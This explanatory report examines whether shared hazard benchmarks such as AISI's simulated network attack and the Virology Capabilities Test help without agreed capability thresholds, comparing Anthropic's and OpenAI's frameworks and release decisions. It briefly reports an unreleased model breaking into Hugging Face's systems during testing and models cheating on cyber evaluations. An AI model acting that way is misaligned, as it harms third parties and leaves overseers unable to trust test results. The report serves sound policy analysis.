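# Whether common AI hazard benchmarks help without shared capability thresholds

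## What are hazard benchmarks, capability thresholds and required safeguards?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, most often by making biological weapons or attacking computer systems. A hazard benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way each time, that measures one such ability. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer says it must have stronger protections. Required safeguards are the protections it has promised to put in place at that point, such as limiting who can use the model or guarding its weights more tightly (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy). Many large developers set all this out in a published policy called a safety framework.

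Developers choose many of their own tests and set their own thresholds, so outsiders struggle to compare the results. This has led to proposals for a common suite, a set of hazard benchmarks run on several developers' models under the same conditions. A common suite would make the scores comparable, but each developer would still decide which score indicates danger and how to respond.

One of the two benchmarks that come up repeatedly in this debate is "The Last Ones" (TLO), built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, the network is small and undefended, and the attacking model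 starts with access to it.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is a set of multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that 57 expert virologists helped develop the original 322 questions, many of which include images. Many questions come from practical problems the contributors had faced in their own laboratories, and the writers meant the questions to be hard to google.

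### From a test to a release decision

A benchmark score affects what happens to a model only through a series of further judgements, and a common benchmark suite would standardise the early ones.

| Link | What it settles | Example, using TLO | Under a common suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | What the model has to do | The 32-step attack | Same for everyone |
| Conditions | Tools, computing budget, number of attempts | A fixed budget for each attempt | Same for everyone |
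| Score | How to count success | Average number of steps completed | Same for everyone |
| Interpretation | What the score implies outside the test | Could the model break into a defended company? | Each developer decides |
| Risk level | The category the model goes into | "High" or "Critical", in OpenAI's terms | Each developer decides |
| Required safeguards | What protections follow | Vetting of users, tighter security for the weights | Each developer decides |
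| Release decision | Who gets the model, and how | Selected security firms, or the public | Each developer decides |

Even the top three rows are harder to specify than they look. VCT had 322 questions when it came out in April 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the full benchmark as having 279 questions, but gives the Beam model's results on only the 107 that don't require images. Two developers can therefore publish VCT scores based on different sets of questions.

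Test conditions probably matter more. Models now work on a task for a long time, calling tools and revising their attempts, and how far they get depends on how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the tester lets them use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including TLO, with much larger token budgets than usual and repeated chances to submit an answer. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity, and newer models usually got further when budgets were large. A low score may therefore mean only that the model ran out of budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report performance as a curve over a range of budgets, describe the protocol in full, and compare generations of models only at matched budgets.

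Anyone designing a common suite therefore has to choose between a tight token cap, which makes models easier to rank, and a looser one, which shows more of what they can do. On one of its simpler sets of cyber tasks, AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time, and it acknowledges that the cap understates their abilities. On TLO it allows up to 100 million. Judging whether a model has become dangerous requires knowing its full ability. That takes elicitation, which means putting effort into tools, attempts and computing budget to draw the ability out. Identical conditions don't guarantee good elicitation, since a setup that suits one model can hold another back.

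A benchmark score also depends on how testers count success. McFadyen and colleagues score TLO by the share of its 32 steps completed, but a tester could instead count only the runs that reach the end. A hypothetical model that always stalls on the last step would score 97% by the first method and zero by the second.

A careful suite can settle all of this. After the score, the developer is on its own.

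Developers then have to interpret the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of common practice from an industry body for AI developers, describes several ways to do this. The least demanding is to compare the new model with older ones. If it scores consistently lower than a model the developer already judged safe enough to release, it is probably acceptable too. If that comparison is inconclusive, the developer can ask experts what currently stops a would-be attacker, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and test whether the model removes that obstacle. The most demanding method is to simulate a large part of the attack. Novices attempt it with and without the model, and testers measure the uplift, which is how much the model improves the novices' chance of success.

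Benchmarks are mostly used to compare a model with older ones. TLO is arguably closer to a simulated attack, though without defenders, and VCT to a test for a missing skill. Neither comes with instructions for interpreting the result. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI developers and concluded that benchmarks were the only kind whose results outsiders could easily compare numerically across companies. They considered a poor score good evidence of little added risk, but a good score "highly ambiguous". The VCT paper reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A model that scores higher has beaten the experts' average on a written test, but its score doesn't show whether an amateur using the model could grow a virus.

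The developer must then compare its interpretation of the evidence with its threshold. Most thresholds describe in words what a model could do or help someone do, so the developer also needs a trigger, an observable result such as a test score that counts as crossing the threshold. Few companies have set numerical triggers for their thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, identifies xAI and Magic as relying heavily on benchmark figures, unlike most of the others. An inconclusive result can also be a trigger. The government-backed *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because models had set off early-warning tests, or because the developers could not rule out that a model had crossed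 a threshold.

Under the framework, the developer promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a given risk level. The levels differ between companies. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, OpenAI had two named levels, G42 had four numbered ones and NVIDIA had five. The promises also differ in form. Some developers list the safeguards in advance, while others commit to a second assessment, with safeguards in place, before they decide whether to release the model.

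A developer ultimately chooses a release condition: access for internal staff only, for vetted customers, for the public through an online service, or for anyone through downloadable weights. This choice also affects the judgement of risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who have the weights can copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections. The same ability therefore does more damage under open release than behind a vetting procedure. Two developers could see the same score, both reason honestly, and still owe the public different safeguards, so a difference in safeguards doesn't always mean that one of them is being lax.

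### Training compute, capability, and outcome or risk

A threshold is a point fixed in advance above which extra protection becomes necessary. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares it to the number of hot days that make a heatwave. The difficulty with AI is deciding what to measure.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest thing to count. It is measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), participants who favored compute thresholds said that they are simple to measure and that outsiders can verify them. Others worried that developers could game them and that they would soon go out of date. The experts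 widely agreed that compute should not be the only basis for deciding whether a system poses unacceptable risk. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from the AI developer Cohere, similarly argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. A compute threshold can miss a small, efficiently trained model with a dangerous skill and take up testers' time with a large, harmless one.

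A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, a model was rated High for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful weaknesses.

Outcome and risk thresholds are defined by harm. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 set its cyber threshold at enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage when one does. A full risk threshold would put a figure on acceptable expected harm, much as aviation regulators set a tolerable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Company frameworks typically have no such figure, although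 California's law on frontier AI does define a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars in damage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats outcome thresholds as a separate, less numerical type, in which the developer names the outcomes it will not tolerate and asks whether its model would uniquely enable a route to one of them.

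Whether a threshold is defined by ability or by expected harm can change whether a model reaches it. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could meet OpenAI's definition of High without yet reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Ability is mostly a property of the model, while expected harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model, what they could already do without it, and how well their targets defend themselves.

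Capability thresholds nevertheless became the usual kind, mostly for practical reasons, and nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had them. Aviation has a long record of failures from which to estimate probabilities, while frontier AI has almost none, may fail in ways nobody has seen, and causes harm through people and institutions that are hard to model. A developer that set a numerical limit on risk would therefore have trouble showing whether it was within that limit. It can measure training compute exactly, but compute is a poor guide to danger. Capability is easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than compute, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends it as a compromise, while conceding that a threshold based on capability alone can miss how people will use a system. Risk estimates can also inform capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues use estimates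 of expected harm to help decide where to set a capability threshold, but their calculation does not include the release decision.

This compromise is also why benchmarks are so important to the argument, since a test score seems like the natural evidence of what a model can do. Benchmarks aren't needed to find out how much compute went into a model, and they couldn't provide a full estimate of risk.

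### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The practice is about three years old. METR introduced the idea in 2023, Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI adopted one before the end of the year. Each company wrote its framework for its own use.

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to do the same, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company would also explain how it had chosen its thresholds, give examples of them, and check how close its models were to breaching them. If no safeguards could keep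 a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy that model.

These promises are voluntary but fairly strong, and each company sets its own thresholds. The signatories could define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. They agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold had been breached, and that trusted outsiders, including home governments where appropriate, should have a say in setting it. They did not agree on a common level, test or trigger.

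Some who welcomed the deal already wanted it to go further. In the UK Government's announcement, Beth Barnes, the head of METR, called international agreement on "red lines" vital, and Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher on long-term AI risk, argued that thresholds need to be "interoperable", so that they protect other people as well as the company's own users. Four more companies have since joined, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still found the leading developers' thresholds ad hoc, thinly justified and hard for third parties to compare.

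Suppose two developers run TLO under identical conditions, and both report that their models complete an average of 20 of the 32 steps. One decides that a model this capable could help criminals attack real companies, and restricts it to vetted customers. The other points out that the simulated network had no defenders, and releases its model to everyone. Both scores are accurate, and both developers have followed their own frameworks. What does a common benchmark change if developers haven't agreed which safeguards a given score requires?

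## How does each developer turn a test score into a risk level today?

A developer has to compare a test score with a threshold, and most thresholds are a sentence or two of prose, so the wording matters a great deal. Companies keep revising it. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July.

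OpenAI sets out its risk thresholds in two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, contains the company's own thresholds, called High and Critical. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out similar thresholds as numbered tiers to meet Californian and European legal requirements. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not appear to have published a replacement yet, and on 1 September it was still classifying a model by the existing definitions. Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025.

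### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR and Anterola et al. quote OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording on weapons and cyberattacks. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's High threshold for AI research.

| Risk | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Upper: stands in for the rare experts needed to design new ones | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at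 severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | None | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and runs new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or research automation doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Separate levels for machine-learning research |

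On biological weapons, Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's High threshold are similar. Both concern someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a dangerous agent. The developers differ in their baseline, meaning what that person could have done without the model. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for its upper threshold, is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

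With a fixed baseline, small gains from successive models add up toward the threshold. If developers instead measured uplift against whatever was already on the market, each new model might add only a little, and a long series of models could become very dangerous without any of them crossing a threshold. Meta's framework is more exposed to this problem because its threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios Meta has identified. Meta could presumably argue that an equally capable rival model had already made the scenario possible.

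Anthropic last revised its upper biological threshold in May 2026. The equivalent threshold in 2025 covered help to the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. The current one covers a model that could help a team do work for which it would otherwise need to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The team might have, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, and the weapons could do harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

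It is hard to tell which side of these lines a VCT score would fall on, because VCT measures troubleshooting and OpenAI's governance framework gives troubleshooting as an example in two tiers. The examples for the lowest biological tier include troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step procedures. The examples for the next tier, which uses the same definition as High, include "accurate and successful troubleshooting" with information a non-specialist would struggle to find. Someone at OpenAI has to decide how well a model must troubleshoot to reach the higher tier.

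The three companies differ most on cyber. Anthropic's version 2.2, from May 2025, described a worrying set of abilities, such as discovering chains of unknown software flaws, but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026 without settling either. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, but that no policy commitment depends on the results. An Anthropic model therefore can't cross a cyber threshold in the company's framework, however well it does on TLO. Anthropic can still restrict the model, and it says in version 3.0 that it may pause development in cases the policy doesn't cover.

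OpenAI has two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model at Critical also needs safeguards against misuse and other harms during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind has a single level, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's High. They find no equivalent to Critical at either of the other companies.

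OpenAI's scale also has no cyber tier above Critical, because the top cyber tier in the company's governance framework repeats the definition of Critical. OpenAI put its first model in that category in September 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least one risk tier that the model in question has not reached, so whatever replaces the Preparedness Framework will presumably need a higher tier.

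Developers set their thresholds for AI research at very different levels. OpenAI's High threshold, giving every researcher an excellent assistant, would be reached before a threshold that requires replacing all of them. The gap could be years, or perhaps only months at the current pace. One developer could therefore honestly report that it had crossed its threshold for automated research while another, with an equally capable model, honestly reported that it hadn't.

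### Ability and added harm

OpenAI bases its cyber thresholds on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its on added harm, so one model can meet OpenAI's definition of High without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. In a hypothetical example, criminals without AI attempt 1,000 serious attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. A new model can run such attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-protected companies, so it meets OpenAI's definition of High. With its help, criminals make 1,500 attempts a year and 4% succeed, which raises the expected annual loss by $200 million, to $300 million.

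The model has added $200 million of expected harm. Google DeepMind's wording gives no figure for "severe scale", but if it means $1 billion a year, borrowing the amount that California's law applies to a single incident, the model falls well short. If more criminals joined in and made 10,000 attempts a year with the same success rate, the expected loss would rise to $2 billion, above that threshold, even though the model's abilities and test scores hadn't changed.

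At least on paper, a developer couldn't lower a model's risk level by restricting access to it. Google DeepMind defines its levels as the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", so it considers customer vetting only after deciding whether a model has reached a level. The number of would-be attackers and the state of their targets' defenses do count in that decision.

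### The other nine frameworks

METR's comparison, last updated in December 2025, covers nine more companies. METR identifies capability thresholds in the frameworks of six of them (Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI), but not in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. NVIDIA has five risk levels, but METR does not count them as capability thresholds.

Nine of the twelve companies also set conditions for halting a release. These are the same nine that have capability thresholds, except that Naver, which has no thresholds, is included and Magic is not. Eight companies set conditions for halting development.

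Two companies may use the same label to mean different things, which could easily mislead a regulator who reads "High" in both their reports. On Microsoft's scale, which runs from Low to Critical, a model is High if it meaningfully helps a PhD-level expert to develop and deliver a novel weapon, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one. At OpenAI, a model that helps novices with known threats is High, and one that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat is Critical.

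### Numbers fixed in advance

The most transparent way to turn a test score into a risk level is to write down the benchmark, the score and the consequence before testing the model. Anyone with the result can then check whether the developer followed its own rule.

xAI and Magic come closest to this. Even so, xAI describes its framework as setting out quantitative thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize", which leaves it plenty of room. Magic combines its use of benchmarks with a promise to develop detailed tests of dangerous capabilities, with advice from experts, before it deploys frontier coding models. METR found commitments to full elicitation in seven frameworks, and neither xAI's nor Magic's was among them. That is an awkward combination, because a developer that leans on a number has the most to lose from a test that fails to draw out what the model can do.

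Anthropic tried fixed numbers and largely gave them up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the original 2023 policy tied capability levels to required protections and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The policy also fixed much of the testing procedure, including the computing power to spend on elicitation (1%), the time between tests (three months) and the margin to leave for further scaling before a model reached the threshold (a factor of six).

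In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. Its policy page lists the shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026): one round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also concluded that its techniques could not support confident predictions about the margin, and that rushing to meet a three-month deadline made the tests worse.

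Anthropic then replaced predefined tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise an alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons, but the change also removed a rule that outsiders could have held the company to.

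One part of Anthropic's policy still uses numbers, though they don't refer to a benchmark. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

Anthropic gives an example of what it means to double the rate of progress. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, the combined improvement is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. It does not mean that researchers get twice as much done, since that might speed up progress by much less.

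Progress must be twice as fast as the company would have expected without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the quickest sustained progress it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

This is probably the most carefully specified trigger in any of the three companies' frameworks, yet Anthropic has had to amend it twice in 2026. In April it clarified that the threshold refers to the speed of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company can also declare it crossed based on progress it expects but has not yet observed.

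### Ruling a level out

Before releasing a model covered by its governance framework, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. A low score on some of these tests can help rule a level out. A high score doesn't establish that the model has reached it, and OpenAI then looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behavior.

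Tasks that are much easier than a real attack work like a medical screening test. A model that fails them almost certainly can't carry out the attack, but if it passes, the tester learns only that it can do those particular tasks.

A low score rules out a dangerous capability only if it reflects the most the model can do. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better tools and methods. So a score just under the threshold doesn't firmly rule the capability out. OpenAI adds safety margins to account for this, but doesn't publish their size.

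A developer also needs a policy for inconclusive results. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did something similar in August 2026 with Astra, a model then in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), results from internal tests and expert assessments were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyber. While testing continued, it tightened security and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. By 1 September it had enough evidence to state, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the definition of Critical.

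Amazon, by contrast, promises to apply safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed one of its thresholds. Taken literally, that puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. If both companies had a model with the same middling score on the same benchmark, one that neither proved the ability nor ruled it out, OpenAI's practice would point toward stronger safeguards, while Amazon's wording wouldn't yet require any. Agreeing on the text of a threshold would not remove this difference, because the companies would also have to agree on what to do when a result is inconclusive.

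Ruling out that a model has crossed a risk threshold gets harder as models improve, because more of them pass the easy tests. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research, but reported that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on that verdict alone, Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

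### Committees and written arguments

OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by making what it calls a holistic judgment of all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, have the final say. They base their decision on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months with some redactions. The report must explain what the models can do, how people might misuse them, how they might cause harm on their own, what protections are in place, and why the remaining risk is worth taking. If the argument depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models already create much of the danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,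 a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. It makes eight main claims, several of which have subclaims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Others address how likely existing protections are to prevent a catastrophe. The section then lists the argument's limitations, including the possibility that the models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. A test score can support one of the claims, but no single score decides the outcome.

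A written argument can account for evidence that no benchmark captures. For example, a model may score well on a test but keep making a mistake that would ruin a real attack. But two competent groups can read the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks the best remedy is for third parties to judge the arguments.

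Anthropic's own policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Otherwise, the company is still working toward making outside review routine.

OpenAI is also moving toward safety cases, structured arguments of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an aspiration, and the company was still working on a framework for them.

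A judgment can also be wrong. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since required closer monitoring during reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for every model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost.

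That requirement uses an existing model as the baseline, so it doesn't depend on anyone deciding whether a model is High or Critical. Anthropic's promise of a sabotage report for any model clearly beyond Opus 4.5 works the same way. Benchmarks are fairly good for comparing two models, but each company's baseline is its own model, and a rival has no reason to use it.

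## Has the same result led different developers to different actions?

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a model that could sometimes complete AISI's simulated network attack. The companies gave the public very different access to the two models, and only OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold. The details don't support the conclusion that the missing threshold explains the difference in access.

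### Two models on TLO

AISI had already run at least eight earlier models on TLO, and none had finished it.

| Model | Result on TLO | Runs and token budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No complete attack; behind Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 runs to 10 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | No complete attack; behind Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 runs to 10 million, 5 to 100 million |
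| GPT-5.3-Codex | No complete attack; behind Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 runs to 10 million, 5 to 100 million |
| GPT-5.4 | No complete attack; behind Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 runs to 100 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No complete attack; average of 16 steps out of 32 | 10 runs to 100 million |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 complete attacks in 10; average of 22 steps | 10 runs to 100 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 complete attacks in 10 | 10 runs to 100 million |
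| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 complete attacks in 10 | 10 runs to 100 million |

The oldest models had a tenth of the token budget, so the top row can't be compared fairly with the bottom ones. Mythos Preview appears twice because AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved at a different point in development.

GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview completed the attack equally often, and the newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed both by the same margin. The newer version succeeded in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, but that is too few runs to be confident that the newer version was the stronger model. If the two were equally good and nine of their twenty runs succeeded, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test). Reliably telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one would take 40 or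 more runs of each model.

Cheating by models is another reason not to rely on a difference of three runs. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The two models also performed similarly on AISI's shorter cyber tasks. Six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Under AISI's tight token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. With the cap removed, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. However, these tasks were nearly saturated, so the results might not have shown a real gap between the models. The newer Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

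### What each company did

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber, but below Critical. To rule out Critical, OpenAI gave the model a large computing budget and set it to find and exploit flaws in widely used, well-defended software (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). The model didn't produce a working exploit of critical severity for any of these programs in their standard configurations. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 to the public with stronger cyber safeguards than before, and invited security professionals to apply for access with fewer safeguards.

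Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited number of partners that maintain important software, and restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes classifiers that automatically detect three kinds of use, from developing computer worms to looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic chose not to have the classifiers block anything, so that vetted defenders could work freely.

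These two responses are hard to rank by strictness. The public could use GPT-5.5, with some requests blocked, but couldn't use Mythos Preview, whereas Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview without those blocks.

### Did the missing threshold cause the difference?

Anthropic was the stricter of the two developers on public access, whereas one would expect it to have been more permissive if the missing threshold had caused the difference. Anthropic added a footnote clarifying that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

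Readers disagreed about what that footnote implied. One interpretation in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* was that the policy had failed to hold back a dangerous model. A commenter replied that Anthropic might only have meant that the danger was specific, rather than the runaway general capability the policy addresses. Both interpretations can be true, because the policy didn't cover the risk that led Anthropic to withhold its best model, and Anthropic's management relied on its own judgment instead. Management could have decided otherwise without breaking any commitment on cyber risk.

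The evidence each company relied on probably explains more. Anthropic based its decision on finding that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. OpenAI had looked for a similar ability in GPT-5.5 and hadn't found it at the level its Critical definition requires. TLO couldn't have revealed this difference, because AISI had built a weak path into the network for models to find. Two models can finish TLO equally often and still differ greatly in how well they break into well-defended software.

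The difference may be smaller than the companies' accounts suggest, since they chose different targets and test setups. Outside testers working with Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could not produce any novel exploits against a properly configured, fully patched sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted programs). *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, notes the skeptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe could mean that Anthropic was overcautious, that OpenAI's safeguards worked, or that few capable attackers had tried yet.

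If Mythos Preview was as good at finding zero-days as Anthropic reported, it might have counted as Critical rather than High under OpenAI's definitions. OpenAI would have had to decide whether its exploits worked on enough well-defended systems with little enough human help. So the two companies might have treated these models differently even if both had used OpenAI's exact thresholds.

### A pair that fits the explanation better

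TLO did not determine OpenAI's rating. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 as High for cyber, though neither had completed TLO in AISI's tests. High therefore covered both those models and one that completed TLO in three runs out of ten. These ratings are consistent because OpenAI doesn't define High by TLO. Anterola and colleagues call TLO the best public proxy for the kind of multi-step attack that developers' cyber thresholds describe, but not a direct estimate of success in real crime.

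Comparing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 gives better evidence that thresholds matter. Opus 4.6 was the stronger of the two on TLO. OpenAI's framework required strong cyber safeguards before GPT-5.4 could go on sale, while Anthropic's policy required none for Opus 4.6, which went on general sale. The model with the better score therefore came with the weaker obligation, as one would expect if thresholds matter more than scores. But different obligations don't necessarily lead to different actions. Anthropic could have chosen to protect Opus 4.6 just as well, in which case the only effect of the missing threshold was that the public had no guarantee of that protection.

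The contrast is sharper for models with downloadable weights. In July 2026, AISI reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI had deployed its first High model for cyber in February. If the lag held, anyone could probably download a model of roughly that ability by September without being vetted, and could remove its safeguards. AISI's comparison wasn't based on TLO alone, so it doesn't show that the two models would have matched GPT-5.3-Codex on TLO's 32 steps.

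### Same level, different release

A risk level doesn't determine a release decision, even within one company. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol the same cyber rating as GPT-5.5, High. Yet at the US government's request, OpenAI began the GPT-5.6 launch with a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's framework allowed a wider release, as Anthropic's had for Mythos Preview.

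Anthropic, meanwhile, moved closer to OpenAI's approach by releasing its next large model in two forms. It offered Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI similarly combined a guarded public model with looser access for vetted professionals, though the two companies had not agreed on a threshold.

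### Biology

Anthropic and OpenAI do have similar lower thresholds for biological weapons, and there they have also acted similarly.

| Model | VCT result | Test conditions | Developer's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | Anthropic's version of the test | Overall risk picture similar to Mythos Preview's |
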